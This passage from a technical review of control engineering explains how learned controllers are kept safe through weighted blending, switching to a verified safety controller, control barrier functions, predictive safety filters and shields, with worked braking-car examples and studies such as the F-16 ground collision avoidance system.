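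Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove that this can happen with almost any linear controller if the machine has at least two state variables and enough independent controls. For any such controller and any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second controller that stabilises the machine on its own but makes the blend unstable.

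Cheng and colleagues obtained a stability guarantee for their blend by treating the advisor as a disturbance that a robust safety controller can withstand. According to the 2022 paper, the guarantee requires the two controllers to differ by at most a fixed amount in every state. Li and colleagues object that real controllers may behave entirely differently far from the target, and that blending two controllers gains little if they always agree closely.

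Their own method never increases the weight given to the advice. The weight starts at 1 and drops at each step by a fixed amount α, or by more depending on the observed errors, until the state reaches its target or the weight reaches zero. With α = 0.01, the linear controller has sole control after at most 100 steps. They prove that the machine is then stable, provided its behaviour is close enough to linear. Their bound on cost also requires the advisor to be close to optimal already.

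One simulated test was balancing a pole on a cart, using a linear model with errors of about 50% in mass and length. Two of the four trained policies became unstable when the pole started at a large angle, but the adaptive blend did not. Another test was car charging, with a policy trained before the Covid-19 pandemic. On pre-pandemic days, the blend matched the policy. After people began working from home and charging patterns changed, the blend earned an average reward of 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the policy.

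Stability, however, only describes how the state behaves eventually. The proof allows the state to grow for as long as the advisor still has some weight. If it grows by 10% a step for 100 steps, it becomes almost 14,000 times as large before it starts to shrink. The system is still stable by definition, but its state would have left any realistic safe set long before step 100.

### When the advisor reveals its estimates

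So far, the advisor has supplied only its chosen action (or, in the 2021 paper, its forecasts). Many trained policies choose by estimating the future cost of each action, known as its *Q-value*, and taking the action with the lowest estimate. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) asked in *Beyond Black-Box Advice* whether access to these estimates improves the trade-off between consistency and robustness.

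Their method carries out the action closest to the advice within a radius R of the safe action. If the advisor reveals only its choice, R is a fixed fraction w of the distance between the two proposals, which gives the familiar blend. They prove that this procedure can make better use of good advice only by trusting the advisor more, which makes the worst case worse.

Q-values give the machine a way to check the advisor as it goes along. Suppose the advisor estimates that the rest of the run will cost 10. The next step costs 3, and the advisor now puts the remaining cost at 9. Together that makes 12, so the first estimate was 2 too low. This difference is the *temporal-difference error*. The method adds up these errors and reduces the radius accordingly:

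R = |u_advisor − u_safe| − c · (sum of errors so far)

with a constant c, and R = 0 if the result is negative. For the car, the proposals are 7 m/s² apart. With c = 0.5 and accumulated errors of 4, the radius is 5 and the car holds its speed. At 14 the radius is zero and the car brakes fully.

With a suitable c, the method is 1-consistent, and its worst case approaches that of the safety controller alone as the run gets longer. No fixed weight achieves both of these properties. Cheng and colleagues had already based their weight on the temporal-difference error, but as a heuristic.

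All these adaptive schemes learn from errors already made. That works when errors are frequent and do little harm, as in charging cars. If the only harmful event is a collision, the estimates of an advisor that predicts no collisions will look perfect until one happens.

Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, adds hard limits by putting the weight inside a model predictive controller. The weight blends two forecasts of the unknown quantities, and the controller plans with the result while keeping the machine inside a controlled-invariant set. Li proves that a plan always exists, whatever weights the learning procedure produces, so the safety comes entirely from the constraint.

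It also comes from the strong assumption that any action keeping the machine in the set for one possible value of the unknowns does so for all of them. For the car, an acceleration that is safe on a dry road would have to be safe on a wet one.

### A blended steering controller

Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, tested a fixed-weight blend on a simulated car returning to its path at 15 m/s. The advisor is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning from random starts up to 0.4 m off the path and 0.10 radians off course. The other is a model predictive controller that plans 15 steps of 0.05 seconds, keeps the steering angle within 0.4 radians, and changes it by at most 0.15 radians per step. The car carries out the blend of their commands, clipped to 0.4 radians.

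Tatari tried eight weights for the advisor, between 0.5 and 0.94, on one standard task that started 0.2 m off the path. The score improved with every increase in weight, which is hardly surprising, since the advisor tracked the path best and the task contained no failures that would have counted against it. Tatari settled on 0.92, which scored almost as well as 0.94 and left the predictive controller slightly more influence.

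| Controller | Tracking error, standard task | Tracking error, tyres 20% less stiff | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | 2.8 cm | 3.0 cm | 0 of 125 |
| Trained policy | 1.7 cm | 1.8 cm | 3 of 125 |
| Blend, w = 0.92 | 1.7 cm | 1.8 cm | 3 of 125 |

The 125 runs combine 25 starting positions with five separately trained policies, and a run diverged if the car strayed more than 1 m from the path. The blend failed in exactly the same three runs as the policy alone. All three started at the corners of the training range, where the policy had seen almost no examples. (Only two of the five policies failed, so the figure of 2.4% is a rough one.)

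The blend didn't help because the predictive controller had too little weight to correct the policy. When the policy steers fully in the wrong direction, it contributes 0.37 radians to the command. The predictive controller can oppose it with at most 0.03 radians, so the car still turns 0.34 radians the wrong way. Even with equal weights, the two commands would only cancel out. Tatari proposes lowering the policy's weight when the car's sensors or messages from other vehicles indicate unfamiliar conditions, but has not tested this.

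The alternative would be to include a cost for departing from the advice in the predictive controller's objective, and solve the problem under the steering limits. This would take little extra computation, because the blend already requires the predictive controller to solve a problem of the same size at every step. It would also enforce the limit on how fast the steering may change, which the blend can break. If the policy's command jumps from one extreme to the other, its share of the blend alone changes by 0.74 radians in one step, almost five times the limit.

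Tatari expects the constrained version to prevent the three failures as well. But as written, its constraints limit only the steering, not where the car may go. To guarantee that the car stays near its path, the plan would also have to end in a safe set. Tatari intends to add this requirement in a companion paper.

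## Hard override by switching to the safety controller

In a blend, a dangerous proposal still contributes to the command. Under switching, the machine carries out either the advisor's proposal exactly as it stands or the safety controller's action, never a mixture. A *monitor* chooses between them. Hobbs and colleagues give the procedure that it runs at every step:

1. The advisor proposes an action.
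2. The monitor uses the model to predict the next state under that action.
3. If the safety controller could still recover from the predicted state, the machine carries out the proposal.
4. Otherwise, the machine carries out the safety controller's action.

The *recoverable region* R is the set of states from which the safety controller can recover. R is a safe set in which the safety controller's own action, not just some available action, always keeps the machine inside R.

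*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves by induction that switching is safe. Suppose the machine is in R at some step. If the advisor's proposal passes the monitor's check, the next state is in R, because that is what the monitor checks. If the proposal fails, the safety controller acts instead, and from any state in R it keeps the machine in R. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it and never fails. The proof holds for any advisor, including a neural network, a pilot or a random number generator.

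For the braking car, R is the set S of states from which full braking avoids the obstacle. When the car is moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 52 m, accelerating at the advisor's proposed 2 m/s² for half a second would leave a gap of 41.75 m, but the car would then need 44.1 m to stop. The monitor rejects the proposal and the car brakes at 5 m/s², although an acceleration of 0.93 m/s² would also have been safe. Half a second later, the car is moving at 17.5 m/s with a gap of 42.6 m and needs 30.6 m to stop, so it still has 12 m to spare.

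If the model includes disturbances, the monitor must predict every state that could follow, and all of them must lie in R. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) also describes a check that takes less computation and needs no prediction. This check shrinks R by the furthest the state can move in one step and rejects every proposal made while the state is outside the smaller region.

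### Finding the recoverable region

The monitor rejects any proposal that leads outside R, so the size of R determines how often the advisor runs. For the car, the formula for stopping distance gives all of R. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers use one of three methods.

The oldest way to identify a recoverable region uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which assigns each state a number that falls while the safety controller runs, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. The safety controller therefore never takes the machine out of the set of states where V is below a chosen level. If that set contains no failure states, it is a recoverable region.

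Hobbs and colleagues work through an example in which a mass must keep its position x and its speed v between −1 and 1. The safety controller sets the acceleration to −x − v, like a spring with a damper, and the Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under this controller, V falls at a rate of 0.2x² + 2v². The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. Some states outside the ellipse are also safe. For example, a mass at rest at x = 0.95 has V = 1.08, so the monitor would reject a proposal that led there, although the controller would pull the mass back to the centre. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) say in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* that such ellipses are usually very conservative and therefore restrict the advisor unnecessarily.

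Reachability analysis finds larger regions by computing which states can lead to which others, but it is practical only for machines with few state variables. Nesti and colleagues add that it may need more memory and processing than a real-time system has available.

In the third method, the monitor predicts the next state and simulates the safety controller from there, so it needs no explicit description of R. It accepts the proposal if the simulated run avoids the failure set and ends in a small *backup set* that engineers have already proved safe. For the mass at x = 0.95, the ellipse can serve as the backup set. The simulated mass enters it in less than half a second, so this monitor accepts the state that the ellipse alone ruled out.

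Small backup sets are often easy to find. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can coast on a closed orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. Phan and colleagues apply the method to an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with diabetes. The safety controller cannot reverse an excessive dose, so it can only turn off the pump. The monitor therefore simulates the patient's blood glucose with the pump off and accepts a dose only if the simulated level stays above 4 mmol/L.

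Simulation also works well in a changing environment, because engineers only have to update the simulator. But simulation errors tend to grow with the length of the run, so Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger backup set allows shorter simulations but takes more work in advance.

When the monitor uses simulation, even the safety controller does not need to be verified. Once the monitor has checked a complete plan that ends in the backup set, the machine can store that plan and follow it if the safety controller later fails to produce a good one. The proof then covers the stored plan and the software that checked it. The black-box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues is based on this idea.

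A larger region also changes the safety controller's role. Zhong and colleagues point out that in the original Simplex design, both controllers did the same task, but the safety controller did it less well. In the larger regions that reachability analysis finds, the safety controller may only be able to keep the machine out of danger. The advisor gets more freedom, but each takeover interrupts the task if the safety controller can't continue it.

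### Giving control back

The simplest rule returns control to the advisor as soon as one of its proposals passes the check. Suppose the car's advisor proposes +2 m/s² at every step. Starting 52 m from the obstacle, the car brakes fully for one second. At 15 m/s the proposal passes, so the car accelerates for half a second. It then brakes fully for another three seconds, accelerates again for half a second, and finally stops 10 cm from the obstacle.

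The car stays safe throughout because the induction holds no matter how often control switches between the two controllers. But the rapid switching, which engineers call *chatter*, makes the ride very uncomfortable. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can also wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment on board.

Alternating between controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Take the machine from the discussion of blending, where one controller turns the state (p, q) into (4q, 0) and the other turns it into (0, 4p). If they take turns, (1, 1) becomes (4, 0), then (0, 16), then (64, 0). A monitor with a bounded recoverable region would stop this growth at the boundary, but the machine would keep reaching it. If each controller instead runs for two steps in a row, the state reaches zero.

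A controller's *dwell time* is the minimum time it must stay in charge. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) build a dwell time into the monitor of a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The learned advisor regains control only when its proposal passes the check and the dwell time has elapsed since the takeover. A less strict version allows some quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

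Phan and colleagues instead make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. They tested this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the safety controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, which is its braking distance plus a buffer. The advisor regains control only when the rover is at least 0.81 m from an obstacle, so it cannot trigger another takeover for several steps. For the artificial pancreas, they simulate the advisor and return control if it would not trigger a takeover in the near future.

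A strict condition works only if the safety controller can eventually meet it. If the rover's safety controller only braked, the rover would stay where it stopped, usually closer than 0.81 m to the obstacle, and the advisor would never drive again. So after stopping, the controller picks a safe direction at random, turns the rover and drives it away until the condition holds. It took over in 456 of the 10,000 runs, and in those 456 it was in control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds.

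Returning control too late reduces performance but not safety. In the original Simplex architecture, an advisor that made one unacceptable proposal stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This suited engineers testing new control software, because a failed test was a reason to stop, but it does not suit a delivery robot that has to finish its round.

### A popular rule that can fail

Many systems use a different check. The monitor simulates the machine under the *advisor* for the next T seconds, and the safety controller takes over only if the simulation reaches a failure state. Miller and colleagues show that this rule can be unsafe.

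Suppose the car is again 52 m from the obstacle, with an advisor that always proposes +2 m/s² and a look-ahead of one second. The simulation doesn't predict a collision until 1.5 seconds have passed, when the car is moving at 23 m/s with 19.75 m of road left. The car needs 52.9 m to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 18 m/s. The check should have tested whether the safety controller could still prevent a crash, rather than whether the advisor would cause one within a second.

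A longer look-ahead raises the speed at which the rule fails but doesn't prevent failure. If the advisor holds the car's speed at v m/s, a look-ahead of T seconds triggers the brakes at a gap of at most vT metres, while the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. The rule therefore fails at any speed above 10T m/s. Miller and colleagues make the same point with an abstract machine in which a single action by the advisor makes failure inevitable, but the failure can come any number of steps later.

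Checking the recoverable region removes this danger, but they show that it can also rule out safe uses of the advisor. In their example, the advisor moves the machine back and forth between two states forever without failing. The second state is outside R because the safety controller would fail if it took over there, so the monitor never lets the advisor act. A car has the same problem if the advisor plans to steer round the obstacle and the safety controller can only brake. The monitor stops the car before the advisor can begin to swerve.

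Allowing the swerve would improve performance, but the car's safety would then depend on the advisor swerving correctly, and nobody has proved that it will. If engineers don't trust the advisor, the performance lost by forbidding the swerve isn't a defect of the rule.

### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues treat the choice of controller as an optimisation problem. At each step, a switching policy chooses the advisor or the safety controller and earns a reward that is never negative, such as 1 whenever the advisor is in control. They seek the policy with the highest discounted return among those that never fail.

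Safety is a hard requirement here, but they enforce it with a penalty. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the problem if every step in a failure state earns −p instead of its usual reward, where

p = r_max / (γⁿ · (1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward, γ the discount factor and n the number of states in a deterministic model. Such a model always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. If that policy ever fails, it does so within n steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and loop forever. Even after discounting, the penalty is therefore larger than r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn in total. The policy's return is thus negative if it fails and at least zero if it never does. So if the best return is at least zero, the policy that earns it is safe, and if the best return is negative, no safe policy exists.

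This formula doesn't require the viability kernel, unlike the threshold for penalising an advisor directly, but it does require n, which can make the penalty impractically large. A machine with four state variables, each divided into 100 values, has 100 million states. At γ = 0.995, the penalty would have more than 200,000 digits. If outcomes are random, engineers must also divide by the probability of the least likely path of n steps.

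In their experiments, Miller and colleagues therefore replaced n with the length of a training run, 150 or 400 steps. The formula then gives a penalty of about 420 or 1,500 times the largest reward, but the theorem no longer covers failures after that many steps.

They compared the learned policies with a monitor based on reachability, in simulations where one or more vehicles followed a leader. The table shows the share of time the advisor was in control, averaged over 100 random scenarios for each task.

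| Task | Reachability monitor | Learned switching |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Following a turning leader | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among ground obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither method failed in any of these scenarios, but this doesn't prove that the learned policies are safe. The theorem applies to an exact optimum, which the trained neural networks, with between half a million and two million parameters, may not reach. A policy that fails in 3% of scenarios still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 of them. These networks also serve as the monitor, which is the part engineers verify in the usual design.

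The comparison also has weaknesses on the reachability monitor's side. Except in cruise control, the monitor used the look-ahead rule, so it had no guarantee either. In cruise control it used the recoverable region, but one variation still shows a safety violation in a separate set of runs. The induction rules out a violation unless the run started outside the region or the region was wrong.

A policy that uses the advisor often does not necessarily perform well, either. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control policy for keeping the car in the right zone behind the lead vehicle, it used the advisor only 5.6% of the time.

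### A bound on the probability of failure

Sometimes no recoverable region exists. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a car following another whose speed changes unpredictably. They model the changes as Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so at any distance there is some probability, however tiny, that the gap will close before the follower can react. A monitor that accepted only proposals guaranteed to be safe would therefore reject all of them.

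The *Safe-visor* architecture guarantees a bound on the probability of breaking the safety rules during a run of fixed length. Its safety controller, called the safety advisor, chooses the actions that make a violation least likely. A supervisor checks each action the unverified controller proposes and accepts it if the bound still holds. Otherwise, the machine carries out the safety controller's action.

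The supervisor must account for the history of the run. Suppose the bound is 1% and the supervisor considers only the present state, accepting any proposal that carries a risk of up to 1% from there. If no violation occurs and the machine returns to a low-risk state, it can take the same risk again. After 100 such steps at 1% each, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

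The safety rules can also concern the order of events, which a fixed set of forbidden states cannot express. Zhong and colleagues write the rules as a *finite automaton*, a diagram of stages that tracks how far a run has progressed towards satisfying or breaking a rule.

To compute the probabilities, the method replaces the continuous machine with a finite approximation. The guarantee accounts for the resulting approximation error, which an earlier version of the method assessed only through experiments. For machines with many state variables, the method first builds a model with fewer variables to keep the computation manageable.

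### Switching on real machines

In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used switching to protect a car from collisions its planner could cause. Like a controller with a safety penalty, the planner minimises a single cost that combines distance from obstacles with smoothness and progress towards the goal. The team reports that trading these off sometimes reduced the safety margin so far that noise could cause a collision.

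The researchers left the planner's cost function in place and added a formally verified fallback controller, based on their earlier work on aircraft. The controller allows for uncertainty in how the car and moving obstacles will behave, and it takes over only when few of the car's possible actions still guarantee that it can avoid a later collision. They tested the system in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale car. In demanding simulated scenarios, the fallback significantly reduced collisions.

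The proof of switching also assumes that the monitor and the safety controller run on time, even if the advisor's software crashes. Nesti and colleagues put the advisor on the same chip as the monitor and the safety controller but separated them with a *hypervisor*, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The advisor's neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine. The other runs the monitor and the safety controller, handles the sensors and motors, and can use a real-time operating system. If the network misses a deadline, the safety controller can take over as it would after a dangerous command.

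Nesti and colleagues built two such systems. One balances a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, and its monitor uses a Lyapunov region. The other controls a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. It is hard to write equations that cover everything a rover might meet, so its monitor uses a *safety envelope*, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. They report that experiments on both machines confirmed that the fallback helps prevent faults caused by the learned component. However, an envelope supports the induction only if engineers also show that the safety controller can always keep the rover inside it.

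The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has been in service on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. It simulates its one recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system takes over from the pilot. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The pilot can stop the hard override by interrupting a recovery or turning the system off, and can choose smaller buffers for low flying. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling.

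To decide how late the system should act, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the May 2016 incident, the aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, or about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds. Acting earlier would add margin in the model but might reduce safety in practice, because one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

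## Hard override by the smallest correction

Switching throws away a rejected proposal completely, even when a slight change would have made it safe. The smallest correction changes the proposal only as far as necessary. At every step the filter solves

minimise |u − u_advisor|², subject to f(x, u) being in S

and the machine carries out the result. If the proposal already passes the check, the minimum is zero and the proposal goes through unchanged. For the braking car at 20 m/s and a gap of 52 m, the filter turns the advisor's +2 m/s² into +0.93 m/s², where switching would brake at 5 m/s².

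This design treats safety as a constraint, as switching does, so it never accepts an unsafe action in exchange for an expected benefit. Like a blend, it also penalizes departures from the advice, so the filter changes the advice as little as it can. It needs no advice weight, because the constraint already fixes how much safety the machine gets. A machine with several actuators does need weights to compare corrections, such as how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking. Poorly chosen weights can make the correction clumsy, but the corrected action still passes the safety check.

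If S is the largest safe set, the filter also never overrides the best safe controller, because that controller takes only actions that keep the machine in S, and the filter passes all such actions. Hsu and colleagues show that designers can therefore optimise the advisor for the task alone, with the filter in the loop, and still reach the best performance that safety allows.

What remains is to describe S to the optimiser. Three constructions are common, and they put the computing work in different places:

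| Construction | Form of the safe set | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | a formula, h(x) ≥ 0 | find h | solve a small problem, sometimes by formula |
| Predictive safety filter | all states from which a safe plan exists | find a small set where plans can end | optimise a whole plan |
| Shield | a list of states | search a finite model | look up the permitted actions |

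### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, h = g − v²/10 will do. This is the road that would be left over after a full stop, 12 m in the example. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of αh. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the condition doesn't let h fall, so the machine cannot leave. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than α times its current value per second. h is a control barrier function only if every state in the set has at least one available command that meets the condition.

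For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so that dh/dt = c + b·u, where c and b depend only on the state. The filter then solves

minimise |u − u_advisor|², subject to c + b·u + αh ≥ 0

A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses such programs to reconcile safety and performance in adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with limits on the actuators.

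With a single constraint, the filter doesn't even need a solver. Let σ = c + b·u_advisor + αh, the margin by which the proposal meets the condition. If σ is zero or more, the proposal passes. Otherwise the answer is the nearest point at which the condition just holds:

u = u_advisor − (σ/|b|²) · b

For the car, c = −v and b = −v/5. At 52 m with α = 1, σ = −20 − 8 + 12 = −16, and the formula turns +2 m/s² into −2 m/s². More generally, the filter permits any acceleration up to −5 + 5αh/v. The choice of α decides how early it steps in. At 20 m/s:

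| α (per second) | Gap below which the filter corrects +2 m/s² | Command at 52 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 68 m | −2 m/s² |
| 2 | 54 m | +1 m/s² |

At 40 m all three brake fully. The correction grows continuously from zero to full braking, which avoids the chatter of switching. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the conditions for this, mainly that the advisor's commands and the slope of h also vary continuously.

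The +1 m/s² in the last row is slightly more than the 0.93 m/s² that the half-second test allowed. The rate condition assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A car that held +1 m/s² for half a second would end up 15 cm short of its stopping distance. For machines that act in steps, Schoellig and colleagues give a discrete version, which in its simplest form is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(present state)

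with κ between 0 and 1. Setting κ = 1 requires only that the next state be in S, which is the original test. With κ = 0.5 the car brakes at 1.9 m/s² at 52 m. The discrete condition is not always linear in the command, so the filter may have to solve a small problem that is harder than a quadratic program.

Finding h is hard. The obvious choice, the distance to the obstacle (h = g), doesn't work directly because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration. No command can change that rate at once, so the filter can't use the condition to correct the command. *High-order* barrier functions handle such cases by also limiting how the rate itself changes. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a valid h for a nonlinear machine is generally difficult to construct and usually covers only part of the viability kernel. Engineers who can run a reachability analysis can use its result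 as h.

An h that ignores the limits of the actuators is worse than one whose safe set is small. Suppose a designer assumes brakes of 8 m/s² and uses h = g − v²/16. At 20 m/s and 30 m, h is 5 m, but with α = 1 the condition requires braking at 6 m/s², which the car can't do, so the quadratic program has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to find such conflicts in advance for linear systems, including those that no choice of the constants in the condition can remove.

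A related warning sign is a correction that grows without limit as the state approaches some point. Since the filter makes the smallest correction, any other safe controller would need one at least as large. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) concludes that no safe controller with bounded commands exists in that case.

A valid h guarantees only that the machine stays in the set. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that an advisor that reliably reaches its target on its own may fail to do so with the filter in place, because the filter chooses each correction based only on the present moment.

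### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the whole safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed it from model predictive control. At each step the filter searches for a sequence of T actions, u₀ to u_{T−1}, that solves

minimise |u₀ − u_advisor|²

subject to

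- x₀ is the present state and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)
- every action is within the actuator limits and no x_i is in F
- x_T is in S_f

The *terminal set* S_f is the counterpart of the backup set in switching, and it has a controller that keeps the machine inside it. Only u₀ enters the cost and, as usual in model predictive control, the machine carries out only u₀ before the filter plans again. The rest of the plan shows that the machine can still reach S_f safely after u₀.

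For the car, S_f can be the set of all states in which it is stopped short of the obstacle. With ten half-second steps, the filter finds a plan at 52 m that starts with +0.93 m/s² and then brakes fully. With six steps, it finds no plan at 20 m/s, because the car needs four seconds to stop and the plan covers only three. The six-step filter could protect the car only up to 15 m/s. A longer plan or a larger terminal set would extend the protected region.

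*Recursive feasibility* means that the filter never steers the machine into a state from which no further plan exists. Suppose the filter has a plan that ends in S_f. After the machine carries out u₀, the remaining T − 1 actions still lead to S_f, and one action from the terminal controller keeps it there, which gives a new plan of T actions that meets every constraint. The optimiser may find a plan closer to the advisor's next proposal, but it can always fall back on this one. This holds only if the model predicts the next state exactly. When there are disturbances, designers tighten the constraints so that every plan keeps a margin.

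Some switching monitors also look ahead, but they simulate one fixed backup manoeuvre. The predictive filter searches over all manoeuvres that the model allows. If the model includes steering, the filter can find the swerve that a brake-only safety controller rules out, and nobody has to trust the advisor to complete it.

Choosing T actions instead of one takes much more computation, which the machine has to finish in every control cycle. If the machine is linear and its limits are flat-sided, the problem is still a quadratic program. For a nonlinear machine, the problem is usually nonconvex, so a solver may miss the best plan or run out of time. The machine can then use the rest of the previous plan.

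### Shields for discrete actions

Some machines choose from a short list of actions, such as moving one cell north or east. These actions can't be adjusted slightly, so the filter has to either permit or block each one. Computer scientists call such a filter a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) proposed building one automatically from safety rules written in formal logic, so that it intervenes only when an action would break a rule.

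*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as a *safety game* on a finite model. The agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the action's possible outcomes, and the agent loses if it reaches a failure state. The algorithm marks the failure states as dangerous and works backwards, marking any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, which is the viability kernel of the finite model. The shield blocks every action that could take the agent outside this region.

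Their example is a delivery drone that moves over a grid, and the wind may push it diagonally off course. From one cell next to a building, moving north or east could take the drone into the building, so the algorithm marks that cell in the first round. In the next two rounds it marks cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three moves.

The computing time is proportional to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in reachability analysis. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states. Leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, can make the model much smaller. At runtime, the shield only has to check a list.

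The shield can apply the list before or after the advisor chooses an action. With *action masking*, the advisor selects its preferred action from only the permitted ones. Alternatively, the shield checks the advisor's choice and replaces it if it isn't permitted. If the advisor ranks its actions, the shield can substitute the highest-ranked permitted one, which is the closest discrete counterpart of the smallest correction.

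A game against the worst possible environment may leave no winning region. Designers can then attach probabilities to the outcomes and permit an action if the agent could still keep the risk of failure within a limit ε over a set number of later steps. In a simulated delivery with ε = 0, a drone learned to fly all the way round a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it learned to fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than a drone without a shield.

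Unlike the Safe-visor supervisor, this rule does not account for risks already taken, so an agent's total risk can exceed ε if it keeps taking permitted risks. Könighofer and colleagues accept this because shields that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

### When no action passes

If the model is right and the machine starts in the safe set, at least one action always passes the safety check. On a real machine, a gust stronger than the model allowed for or an obstacle that appears too close can leave no action that passes. For shields, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a prepared fallback, such as braking, landing or permitting only the least dangerous action.

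Filters that solve an optimisation problem usually soften the condition instead, as model predictive controllers do, with a *slack variable* δ at a price of ρ per unit:

minimise |u − u_advisor|² + ρδ, subject to c + b·u + αh ≥ −δ and δ ≥ 0

If the multipliers are bounded, the exact-penalty theorem guarantees that a large enough penalty makes the filter relax its constraints only in states where a hard filter would have no solution. Schoellig and colleagues note that designers often add a penalty on δ², which weighs most heavily on large violations.

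Suppose an obstacle appears 38 m ahead of the car at 20 m/s. The car needs 40 m to stop, so h = −2, and with α = 1 the condition requires braking at 5.5 m/s². If the slack variable δ measures the missing deceleration in m/s², a penalty weight above 14 makes the car brake at its full 5 m/s² and hit the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. With a weight of 4, the optimal command is to hold the speed, and the car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s. The slack variable therefore guarantees that the optimization has a solution, but the solution is sensible only if the weight is high enough.

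Slack alone does not bring the machine back to safety either. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) construct a softened predictive filter that does. They tighten the constraints along the plan and add a barrier function at its end. They prove that the softened problem always has a solution and that its solutions steer the state back towards the region where the original filter works. Nothing can rescue the car at 38 m, but a predictive filter with a short plan protects only part of the viability kernel, so a machine outside that part may well be able to return.

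### A penalty without an upper limit

The closed-form filter's output is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly where the filter starts to correct. This is a nuisance on a drone, for example, where the filter may choose a velocity that another controller must reach by tilting the drone. That controller works better if it can calculate how the chosen velocity is about to change.

Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, remove the kink by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

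minimise |u − u_advisor|² + ψ · (c + b·u + αh)²

The weight ψ is zero while the machine is far from danger or the proposal meets the condition comfortably. It grows without bound as h approaches zero under a proposal that would break the condition. The solution is

u = u_advisor − [ψσ/(1 + ψ|b|²)] · b

When ψ = 0, the command is the advisor's proposal, and as ψ grows it approaches the closed form of the hard filter. In between, the machine executes a weighted average of the two, with weight ψ|b|²/(1 + ψ|b|²) on the corrected command.

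The proof of safety needs only one line. At the edge of the set, substituting the solution gives

dh/dt = σ/(1 + ψ|b|²)

If the proposal is unsafe, σ is negative. For any finite ψ, dh/dt is then negative too, and the machine leaves the set. Only as ψ goes to infinity does the rate go to zero. For the car at 20 m/s and 40 m, σ = −28 and |b|² = 16. With ψ = 1 the car brakes at 4.6 m/s² and its margin shrinks by 1.6 m per second. With ψ = 10 it brakes at 4.96 m/s² and still loses 17 cm per second. (A linear penalty can reach the limit at a finite price, as the slack variable does, but it brings the kink back.)

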